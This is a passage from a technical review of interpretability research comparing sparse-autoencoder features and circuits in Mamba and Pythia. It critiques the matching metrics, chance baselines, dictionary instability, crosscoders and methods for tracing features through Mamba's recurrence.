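RWKV's features match poorly in both other models, but those models' features match fairly well in RWKV. We would expect this if the RWKV dictionaries contain most of the common features plus many that have no counterpart elsewhere. The extra features could be specific to RWKV, or they could be noise from a badly tuned dictionary, which is plausible because the researchers apparently didn't tune the L1 penalty for RWKV. Training a second dictionary on the same RWKV model would help distinguish the two, since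 noise mostly shouldn't reappear.

The table also shows no clear sign of features that recurrent models share with each other but not with transformers. Mamba's features have slightly better matches in Pythia than in RWKV. RWKV's features have better matches in Mamba than in Pythia, but Mamba also has twice as many candidate features.

### A comparison using overlap

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* reports a much stronger result, with 99.98 percent of Mamba's features aligned with a feature in Pythia-70m. The researchers used one dictionary from the middle of each model and 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They ignored how strongly a feature was active and measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

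J = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

Each of the 12,288 Mamba features was scored by its highest Jaccard similarity (J) with any Pythia feature. A feature counted as aligned if its score was above 0.35, and 12,285 features passed. But the highest score was only 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, a score of 0.35 means they share about 52 of them.

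The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the range of scores, and acknowledge that they had no chance baseline. The chance level depends on how often features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52 percent of tokens would score about 0.35. SAE features are normally active far less often, but the paper doesn't report the rate for the Mamba features, so we can't rule out a chance level that high.

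The low maximum is also surprising because Wang and colleagues found that features for individual tokens often match almost perfectly, and such features should have a high overlap too. Counting every activation above zero, however weak, may have lowered the scores, or one of the dictionaries may be poor. Either way, the 99.98 percent adds little to the evidence from MPPC.

The three features below the cut-off all involve formatting. One is active on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, one on the separators in web addresses, and one on a mixture of timestamps, slashes, hyphens and capital letters. The researchers suggest that Mamba uses features like the first two to reset its recurrent state at a boundary in the text. They didn't examine the state, so this is a guess.

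### What the researchers conclude

Wang and colleagues conclude that most features are similar in the two models, which they call strong evidence for universality across architectures. The comparison with a second Pythia supports that conclusion better than the 0.681 average does, because it shows how much similarity to expect.

The researchers could not identify any feature that exists in only one architecture. A low MPPC does not prove that a feature is unique to one model, because both models may have features for the same complex concept that respond most strongly to different examples. The researchers warn that crosscoders, dictionaries trained on two models at once, could mistake such pairs for real differences. Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because their training objective favours shared features over features that belong to one model (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing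 with Crosscoders*, 2026).

Wang and colleagues also caution that SAEs find only some of a model's features. Rare or subtle features missing from the dictionaries might differ more between architectures than the ones they compared. A dictionary feature might also combine several true features, in which case a close match between dictionaries wouldn't show that the underlying features match.

Two features can be highly correlated without representing the same thing. Olah and colleagues give the example of an image model in which a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated.

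Lan and colleagues propose a version of the hypothesis in which two models' individual features can differ as long as the relations among them are similar, so that one set of directions resembles a rotated copy of the other. They pair features by activation correlation, then compare how the paired features' decoder directions are arranged in each model. Between the middle layers of several pairs of transformers, the arrangements were more similar than for random pairings of features. The same test on Mamba and Pythia would show whether they also arrange their shared features similarly, which MPPC doesn't measure.

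These comparisons also cover only the residual stream, so Mamba and Pythia could have nearly the same features there and still store earlier text very differently.

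## How much of the match comes from the way it is measured?

Chance explains very little of the match between Mamba and Pythia, but simple features probably explain much of it. Many of the closest pairs respond to a single token, such as a bracket or a word ending. Two models that read the same tokens could share such features without having much else in common. The published averages don't show how well the models agree on more abstract features.

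### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand. Pairs with a correlation close to 1 mostly responded to individual tokens, such as prefixes, letters, digits and punctuation marks. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features below about 0.2 had no pattern the researchers could recognise.

GPT-4o's ratings of complexity and consistency gave the same picture. The prompts defined the two scales roughly as follows.

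| Score | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One token, such as an opening bracket | No visible pattern |
| 2 | One word in several spellings or languages | A broad theme without structure |
| 3 | A phrase or category, such as web addresses | A clear pattern with many exceptions |
| 4 | High-level structure, such as return statements in code | A clear pattern with one or two exceptions |
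| 5 | One theme across very different contexts | A clear pattern with no exceptions |

Simpler Pythia features tended to have better matches in Mamba and in the second Pythia. This relation was weaker between two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia. Complex features therefore seem to match less well when the model changes than when only the dictionary does, which suggests that two training runs really produce somewhat different complex features.

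The consistency ratings divided the features more sharply. Nearly all features with an MPPC below about 0.2, roughly the level a random dictionary reaches, were unreadable. So most Pythia features with no counterpart in Mamba can't be interpreted in Pythia either, and their absence from Mamba is weak evidence about which concepts Mamba lacks.

GPT-4o received only 17 tokens of each text sample, so a feature that depends on something several sentences back would look inconsistent or simpler than it is. These long-range features are the most likely to differ between a recurrent model and a transformer.

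Wang and colleagues tried to cancel the effect of complexity by subtracting each feature's score with the second Pythia from its score with Mamba. This works only for features whose scores can differ between models. A single-token feature that scores 0.98 with both models has a difference of zero, and probably would for almost any pair of trained models. More than a quarter of Pythia's features score above 0.95 with Mamba. If the difference is zero for all of these, the average gap of 0.044 rises to about 0.06 for the remaining three quarters. If half of all features are this simple, the gap for the other half is about 0.09. The effect of the model's seed would grow proportionally, so architecture would still matter less than the seed.

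### The missing baseline: an untrained Mamba

Single-token features can appear even when a model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones.

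In Pythia-6.9b, features from copies with random weights scored about as well as those from the trained model. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70m. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. The readable features in the random models therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent embedding, which the later layers pass along even with random weights.

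Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models this number rose with depth, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, features responded to one or a few tokens at every layer.

An untrained Mamba also starts from token embeddings and carries them along its residual stream. A dictionary trained on it would probably contain many single-token features, which would correlate strongly with single-token features in a trained Pythia. Wang and colleagues' random dictionary scored below 0.2 on average, so it evidently has few such features and doesn't test for this. If an untrained Mamba scored 0.4 against Pythia, for example, only about 0.28 of the 0.681 would reflect what training adds. Nobody appears to have run this comparison.

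Reconstruction quality wouldn't reveal the problem. Lan and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of Pythia-70m that kept its original embeddings but had random weights elsewhere. Those dictionaries explained 71 percent of the variance on average, compared with 75 percent for dictionaries trained on the trained model.

Researchers could also control for token identity without any new training by computing each pair's correlation separately for each token, for example using only the occurrences of the word "the". A feature that responds to a token regardless of context hardly varies among those occurrences, so any remaining correlation would have to come from the context.

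### Choosing the best of 589,824 candidates

With 589,824 Mamba features to choose from, some will correlate with a given Pythia feature by chance. How much this raises the score depends mainly on how often the features are active.

Suppose a Pythia feature is active on 5 of the 1 million tokens, and each Mamba feature is active on 5 tokens at random, always at the same strength. The probability that a given Mamba feature shares a token with the Pythia feature is about 5 × 5 / 1,000,000, or 0.000025, so about 15 of the 589,824 Mamba features will share one. One shared token out of five gives a correlation of 0.2, so the Pythia feature gets an MPPC of 0.2 by chance.

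If every feature is instead active on 1,000 tokens, an average candidate shares one token with the Pythia feature and the closest shares eight or nine, so the best correlation is below 0.01. These figures are only a guide, because real activations vary in strength and one very strong activation can dominate a correlation. But they show that chance matters mainly for the rarest features and that an average of 0.681 is far higher than chance can produce.

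Mamba's extra layers make the comparison unfair mainly because a feature often persists in the residual stream for several layers, and each layer's dictionary is another chance to capture it. If one dictionary has a 70 percent chance of learning a clean copy of the feature, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of two independent dictionaries will. Luck matters less, since searching 12 dictionaries instead of 24 in the first example would still leave about 7 lucky candidates and a best score of 0.2.

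A sample of 1 million tokens is small for rare features. If a feature activates only five times, adding or removing one shared token changes the correlation by 0.2. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 times as many tokens in their study of neurons.

### Dictionaries change with the random seed

Two dictionaries trained on the same model can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160m. The dictionaries were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

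They gave each feature a unique partner in the other dictionary, choosing pairs to maximize the average cosine similarity between directions. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features passed. After they trained seven more dictionaries, about 35 percent of an average dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

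Features without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but many were still clearly interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was matched to in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated.

The 42 percent is consistent with the average correlation of 0.806 that Wang and colleagues found between two sets of dictionaries on one Pythia model. They used ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which are more stable, and they compared activations instead of directions. An average also doesn't show how the scores are spread. If 60 percent of features scored 0.97 and the rest scored 0.56, the average would be 0.806.

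Training choices affect stability as well. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in dictionaries with more features or more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the score between their two sets of Pythia dictionaries also fell slightly when they doubled the number of features and when they halved the penalty, which allows more features to be active.

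Requiring unique partners barely changed the share of features that passed. This somewhat eases the concern that MPPC lets several Pythia features match the same Mamba feature, although the test involved only dictionaries on a single model.

Because of this instability, a Pythia feature with no match in the Mamba dictionaries may still exist in Mamba. A better comparison would train several dictionaries on each model and use only the features that recur. Wang and colleagues could already do this for Pythia, since they have two sets of dictionaries for it. They could take the Pythia features that score above 0.9 in the second set and report how well those match Mamba. A low score for one of these features would be much better evidence of a real difference, particularly if the feature also matched well in the second Pythia.

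Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. If so, a high MPPC means that similar dictionaries divide up two models' activations in similar ways, and another method might divide them differently.

### Measuring overlap instead of correlation

The other comparison of Mamba and Pythia, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* by Nagaraj and colleagues, counted 99.98 percent of Mamba's features as aligned. It measured alignment with Jaccard similarity, the share of tokens activating at least one of two features that activate both.

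Jaccard similarity can rank matches in the opposite order from correlation. In the six-token example from the previous section, the Pythia feature had activations (0, 4, 0, 0, 2, 0). Compared with that feature, the Mamba feature (0, 2, 0, 0, 4, 0) has a Jaccard similarity of 1 and a correlation of 0.71, while the Mamba feature (0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.88.

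The best scores all lay between 0.234 and 0.412, so no features would have passed if the cutoff had been 0.5 instead of 0.35. The researchers describe their cutoffs as a way to divide up the observed scores, not as a standard of alignment, but they still present the 99.98 percent figure as support for universality.

To interpret a score of 0.35, one needs to know what two unrelated features would score. Suppose each is active on a share p of tokens, independently of the other. Both are active on p² of the tokens, and at least one is active on 2p − p². Their expected overlap is therefore about

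J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share of tokens on which each feature is active | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 38% | 0.23 |
| 52% | 0.35 |
| 58% | 0.41 |

Unrelated features would produce the whole range of scores in the study if they were active on 38 to 58 percent of tokens. If the features are instead active on 0.1 percent of tokens, a score of 0.35 is about 700 times the chance level and the agreement is real. Without the activity rates, the 99.98 percent figure could reflect either chance or real agreement.

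Very common features on the Pythia side alone would also be enough. If a Mamba feature is active on a fraction p of tokens and a Pythia feature on a fraction q, their chance overlap is pq / (p + q − pq), which rises with q. A Pythia feature active on every token has q = 1, so its overlap with any Mamba feature is p. One such feature would score 0.35 or higher with every Mamba feature active on at least 35 percent of tokens, and a search for the highest score would tend to select it.

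A properly sparse dictionary wouldn't have features this common. If each of the 12,288 features were active on 40 percent of tokens, L0 (the average number of features active per token) would be about 4,900. But about half of the features can be active when training starts, and without a published L0 we can't tell how much training reduced that share.

Two checks would help show how much of the match comes from the measurement, and neither requires training anything. The first is to count how many different Pythia features appear as best matches, since a handful of very common ones would suggest chance overlap. The second is to shift one model's activations by several thousand tokens relative to the other's and repeat the search, which would preserve how often each feature is active but break any real correspondence.

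The cutoff that Nagaraj and colleagues use to classify features as diverging means little. One of the few features they put in that group, the one for the "External links" heading, scores 0.34. If it is active only on that heading, its overlap with its Pythia match is far above chance, and its score is better evidence of a shared feature than a score of 0.40 for a feature active on half of all tokens.

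### Does Mamba pack unrelated formatting into one feature?

Nagaraj and colleagues also propose that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated kinds of formatting. Their evidence is the feature they call a "junk drawer", which responds to timestamps, slashes, hyphens and capital letters. Its best match in Pythia, with an overlap of 0.32, responds only to the line break after a timestamp in a table.

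The mixture could also come from the smaller size of the Mamba dictionary. The researchers reply that the mixture isn't arbitrary, because the feature combines formatting and boundary tokens. They think this points to the architecture more than to a shortage of features. They also say that this argument is only qualitative and that testing it would require dictionaries of equal size, and they treat the case as a source of hypotheses.

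The reply is weak because a dictionary that is too small would also tend to merge related things. Slashes, hyphens and timestamps may well have similar directions in the residual stream, and merging them would reduce reconstruction accuracy only slightly. The feature is also one of the three worst-matching of 12,288, and such features may not be typical. When Wang and colleagues inspected Pythia features with very low MPPC, most were also mixtures, even though Pythia has no recurrent state.

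The proposed cause is also a limit on the memory in Mamba's recurrent state, whereas the dictionary describes the residual stream. Mamba-130m's residual stream is larger than Pythia-70m's, with 768 entries compared with 512.

### Comparing whole sets of features

Lan and colleagues used two measures to compare how two models arrange their paired features. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) looks for weighted combinations of dimensions in one model that correlate, across the paired features, with combinations in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within each model, then checks whether features far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. Neither measure changes when all of a model's directions are rotated together.

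For middle layers of the transformers Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the lower RSA suggests that the distances between individual features match much less closely than the overall subspaces do.

These scores cover only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept a pair only if the two features shared a keyword among the five tokens that activated each most strongly. They also removed cases where several features had the same partner. These filters typically left about 20 percent of the pairs. The keyword rule favours features tied to particular words, so the scores may reflect simple features more than abstract ones.

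Activation correlation didn't always predict SVCCA scores. Some sets of feature pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Mamba and Pythia could likewise have an MPPC of 0.68 whether or not their features are arranged similarly.

### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary for two models. On each token, it computes a single set of feature activations from both models' activations. Each feature has two decoder directions, d_A for reconstructing model A and d_B for reconstructing model B. Their relative length shows which model uses the feature:

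R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

An R near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. If d_A has a length of 0.9 and d_B has a length of 0.1, R is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to model A.

Shared features have an advantage in training because they can reduce the reconstruction error of both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, studied this with 2,048 synthetic concepts, of which about 51 belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B. Every crosscoder design they tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their own design reserves some features for each model, with no connection to the other. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

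They applied this design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and found a feature in Qwen for the Chinese Communist Party's political narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature strongly changed its own model's output, but a version transferred to the other model had almost no effect there. The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs, which varied the seed and the number of reserved features, and the Llama feature appeared in four.

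Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Even a valid exclusive feature shows only that one model has a direction with no linear counterpart in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that the other model may still represent the concept.

For Mamba and Pythia, a crosscoder would be better at finding candidate differences than at measuring overall similarity. If the researcher reserves 5 percent of the features for each model, the crosscoder will have that many exclusive features however similar the models are. A standard crosscoder reserves none, but its training favours shared features. A successful joint dictionary is therefore limited evidence of universality. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary across several language models, concludes only that this is possible for the models it tested.

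Lan and colleagues compared only transformers, and so did Jiralerspong and Bricken. No one appears to have published SVCCA or RSA scores for dictionary features of a recurrent model, or trained a crosscoder on one. Mamba and Pythia would be convenient to compare because they share a tokenizer, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to align Llama's tokens with Qwen's.

### Were neurons the wrong unit?

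Wang and colleagues took the poor match between Mamba's and Pythia's neurons as support for using SAEs. Late in 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who worked on *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an early image model responds to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

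Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that their activations are predictable. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

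The sparsity figures in the companion paper come from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts raised its loss by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family that share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions would have to cover far more neurons.

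Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases. In this study, done through a fellowship at Anthropic, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

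Other researchers remain sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

Even if most neurons are readable, they may not match between models. One network might have separate neurons for cats and dogs, while a second has neurons for pets and wild animals. All four are readable, but none has an exact counterpart in the other network. The new work on readability therefore doesn't overturn Gurnee and colleagues' finding that very few neurons are universal across seeds, because that finding is about matching.

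The new work suggests a better neuron comparison for Mamba. A transformer neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The closest equivalent in a Mamba block is one of the 1,536 readout values after it is multiplied by the gate, because the output projection also multiplies each of these by a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues instead used the activations directly after the SiLU functions, but the block processes these values further before adding anything to the stream.

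A new comparison should also separate positive from negative activations. Suppose a neuron has activations (4, 0, 0, −4, 0, 0) and serves one function when positive and another when negative. Its correlation with a unit that serves only the first function, with activations (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), is 0.77. Setting the neuron's negative value to zero raises the correlation to 1.

Such a comparison would avoid the noise from dictionary training, which accounts for most of the mismatch between SAE features. It would still need a control that compares gated readouts from two Mambas differing only in their random starting weights and data order. If those two match no better than Mamba and Pythia do, the low score for neurons is not evidence of a difference between the architectures.

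## Can features be traced through the recurrence from one token to another?

So far, features can be traced through the recurrence only roughly. One published method traces a feature in Mamba back to an earlier token, and its only worked example comes from a toy model. The method also simplifies the short convolution in each block, and the best-studied circuit in Mamba depends on that convolution.

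A residual stream dictionary can show that a food feature is active at the end of a sentence, but not whether "eat" or "breakfast" caused it.

### Transcoders for whole Mamba blocks

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies transcoders to transformer MLPs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output.

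These vectors link features in different layers. If feature j has activation z_j and decoder vector d_j, and feature i in a later layer has encoder vector e_i, then j contributes

z_j (e_i · d_j)

to the input of feature i at the same token. An activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.4, for example, contribute 0.8. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only in the attention layers, so an MLP's output at a token depends only on its input at that token.

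A Mamba block both mixes information across tokens and processes each token, with no separate MLP. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* (Ruggeri, 2026) therefore trains a transcoder, called a MambaCoder, to predict the whole block's output from the residual stream before the block.

A MambaCoder takes only the current token's residual stream as input, but the block's output also depends on earlier tokens. In the first layer, the input is just the token's embedding, so the MambaCoder makes the same prediction for every occurrence of "so", whatever came before it. Ruggeri acknowledges that a MambaCoder can't separate mixing between tokens from processing within one, but found this a minor issue because most information moves between tokens before the last layer. The post gives no reconstruction errors, which would show how much of each block's output the MambaCoders miss.

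### Unrolling the recurrence

To get from one token to another, Ruggeri uses the fact that Mamba's readout is a sum over the current and earlier tokens. In channel c, position s adds α_ts[c] x_s[c] to the readout y_t[c], where

α_ts[c] = C_t (A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1)) B_s, using channel c's own A and B

The weight α works like an attention weight, and Ruggeri treats each channel as a separate attention head.

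The block then multiplies y_t[c] by the gate g_t[c], and the output projection turns the result into a multiple of a fixed vector o_c. A feature i in a later layer takes the dot product of the residual stream with e_i. Multiplying these steps together gives the contribution of position s, through channel c, to feature i at token t:

contribution = (e_i · o_c) g_t[c] α_ts[c] x_s[c]

Suppose a channel with a single state number writes 2 to its state at the word "eat" and keeps 90 percent of it at each later token. Eight tokens later, 0.86 remains. If C_t is 1.5, the gate is 0.5 and e_i · o_c is 0.8, the contribution is 0.86 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.52.

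The last step is to get from x_s, the vector that leaves the convolution, back to the residual stream. An exact calculation would have to split x_s among the tokens in the convolution's window. Ruggeri instead treats the convolution as a rescaling. For each channel, the method multiplies the contribution by the ratio of the value after the convolution to the value before it at the same token. Ruggeri calls this a "brute approximation" that holds if most of the mixing between tokens happens in the state. The method handles the gate the same way, which is reasonable because the gate does multiply each channel by a number.

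The post's formula also differs from the one above. It omits the output projection, includes an extra decay factor, and takes the gate's ratio at the source token s, although the gate acts on the readout at token t. These may be mistakes in the write-up that don't affect the code.

### The "hungry" feature

Ruggeri trained a 4-layer Mamba on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then trained a MambaCoder on each layer. Given "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited", "glad" and "happy". Given "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 (counting from 0) is strongly active on the last token.

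When Ruggeri artificially activated this feature on the short prompt, the top prediction changed from "excited" to "hungry". In four sample stories that began "Once Upon a Time", activating it turned the plot towards food or cooking. The feature's decoder vector also points towards the embeddings of words like "fork", "bowl" and "delicious".

Tracing the feature back from the last token led to channel 920 in layer 0, which was reading from the position of "eat", and from there to the embedding of "eat". Ruggeri concludes that this channel carries the meaning of "eat" forward to the end of the prompt.

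The experiments show that the feature affects the prediction, but they don't test the path. Ruggeri doesn't report replacing "eat" with another word or switching off channel 920, though either test would be easy. The prompt also contains "toasts" and "breakfast", and Ruggeri doesn't report how much of the feature's activation comes from them.

Even if the path is right, it explains one easily interpreted feature in a tiny model. This example shows that the method can give a sensible answer, but not how often it does. In a 24-layer model, information may also pass through several layers' states before reaching a feature, and approximation errors could build up at each step.

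### The induction circuit in Mamba

When a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, language models tend to predict [B]. Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads. At the position of [B], a head in an earlier layer records that the previous token was [A]. When [A] appears again, a second head, called an induction head, attends to that position and raises the probability of [B].

Wang and colleagues looked for a similar circuit in Mamba-130m using path patching. They ran the model on a normal text and on a corrupted copy with another token in place of B. They copied one internal value from the corrupted run into the normal run, let the change spread only along selected paths, and measured how far B's logit (its score before the model computes probabilities) fell. They used 128 random examples for each of five distances between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens.

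Patching layer 17's state just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 8.1 makes B about 3,000 times less likely relative to any other token. Patching layer 20 lowered the logit by only 0.7 to 2.0. Wang and colleagues describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, although patching layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances.

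They then patched the steps that lead to layer 17's state. To test what the layer needs from A, they used a corrupted text that changed A instead of B.

| What they patched in layer 17 | Token changed | Effect on the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| State just before the second A | B | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Input to the state update, at B | B | About 0 |
| Input to the state update, one token after B | B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
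| Input to the convolution, at B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to the convolution, at the first A | A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

The convolution thus combines A and B at the token after B, where layer 17 writes the combination to its state. When A appears again, the layer reads B from the state.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm, because both store token B together with token A and retrieve B when A appears again. The transformer needs heads in two layers, whereas in Mamba one layer's convolution pairs the tokens and the same layer's state stores the pair and retrieves B. Mamba also stores the pair one token later than the transformer does. Wang and colleagues don't know why, since the convolution already covers both tokens when the model processes B.

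Their paper's introduction mentions using SAEs to investigate this circuit, but the analysis in both the conference version and the earlier preprint uses only path patching. The analysis identifies which layers and positions matter, but not which features.

Two other studies found the same delay. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tested Mamba-370m on texts that name three friends, such as "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren", and then describe two of them giving something to the third. If Lauren and Isaac give a necklace, the model should continue with "Lucas". The convolution in layer 39 moved information about each name one position forward before the layer stored it. Wang and colleagues saw the same shift on this task in Mamba-130m.

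In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recall values from a list of 32 key–value pairs. Mamba learned the task when its convolution covered two tokens, but not when it covered only the current token or when there was no convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about a key to the next key in the list, one token after the value.

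### Why the rescaling is risky

These results conflict with the assumption behind the rescaling. Suppose a channel's values before the convolution are 4 at B and 1 at the next token, and the convolution copies the previous token's value. The value after the convolution at the next token is then 4, and all of it comes from B. The rescaling method computes a ratio of 4/1 and attributes the whole value to the next token instead of B. If the next token's value before the convolution had been close to zero, the ratio would have been very large.

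Applied to the induction circuit, the method would correctly locate the write one token after B, but it would attribute the write to the token at that position and miss both A and B.

In the "hungry" example, the write at "eat" could likewise contain information from "like" and "to", and information about "eat" could enter the state at the following token. Ruggeri's answer is plausible, but the method would have attributed the information to "eat" even if it had come from a neighbouring token.

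The convolution may matter less in other tasks. Arora and colleagues also tested recall on text from an artificial grammar, where related tokens need not be adjacent. Mamba learned this task even without a convolution, using a two-layer circuit similar to a transformer's.

Researchers can avoid the rescaling by tracking the convolution explicitly. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) divide each output of a Mamba block into contributions from individual tokens, including those that arrive through the convolution. The SiLU function after the convolution prevents an exact division, because applying it to a sum isn't the same as applying it to each part and adding the results. For two parts of 1 each, SiLU of the sum is 1.76, but the separate results add up to 1.46. Applying it separately was still the best approximation they found. They also retrained Mamba without this SiLU, which made the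 division exact and preserved performance.

On a copying task, where the correct source of each token is known, LaTIM's average precision was 0.41 to 0.47 for Mamba, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method based on attention-like weights from the recurrence. For Mamba-2, LaTIM scored 0.70 to 0.86 and the earlier method scored 0.49. LaTIM works with tokens, not features, but it would be easy to combine with a sparse autoencoder. The dot product of each token's contribution with a feature's encoder vector would measure how much that token contributes to the feature.

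Both methods also treat the weights α as given, although these depend on the text too. In the induction circuit, the model retrieves B because the second A produces a query that matches what the layer stored. Ruggeri's formula can show that a stored write raised the prediction, but not that the second A caused the model to read it.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) addresses this for Gated DeltaNet. It compares a run of the model with a reference run and also attributes the change in output to changes in the gates, keys and queries. Suppose the state changes from 2 to 5 and the query from 1 to 3, so the readout (state times query) rises from 2 to 15. The state accounts for 9 of the 13 points if the query is fixed at 3, but only 3 if it is fixed at 1. *DeltaTrace* averages these two figures, attributing 6 points to the state and the other 7 to the query. Ruggeri's approach would hold the query at 3 and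 attribute none of the change to it.

### Where to read a stored token

The delay also affects how researchers should interpret features of the state. In "Lucas and Lauren", the information about Lucas enters the state at "and". A researcher who reads the state at "Lucas" might therefore wrongly conclude that the model hadn't stored the name. A feature from an autoencoder trained on writes to the state would be active on "and", so an automated description based on its most active tokens could label it a conjunction feature.

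Ensign and Garriga-Alonso edited the input to layer 39's state update one token after each name. To replace a name, they subtracted its average activation and added the average for another name. This changed the model's answer to the intended name more than 95 percent of the time.

Reading one token later is a sensible default for Mamba, but researchers should check it for each model and layer. For names made of several tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the strongest traces in the state came from the position after the name's first token, not after its last. At the end of a prompt, the newest token may not have entered the relevant state and may exist only in the convolution's store of recent inputs. None of these studies tested whether Gated DeltaNet has the same delay.

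### Later circuits

No one appears to have published a circuit made of dictionary features for a recurrent language model larger than Ruggeri's. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso listed such a circuit as future work in 2024. Sunku Mohan and colleagues also compute attention-like weights from Mamba's recurrence, but they average these weights over channels to score whole tokens and don't connect one feature to another.

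The most detailed recent circuit is in hybrid models. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Layer 19, an attention layer, retrieves the answer, but the three recurrent layers before it determine which key it uses. When the researchers replaced these three layers' output at the final token with their output from a prompt about a different key, the model gave the value of that different key in 99 percent of cases. Copying the recurrent state also redirected the answer.

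Removing the output of these three layers left accuracy at 100 percent, because later attention layers recovered the answer. But layer 19's attention to the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the role of the recurrent layers.

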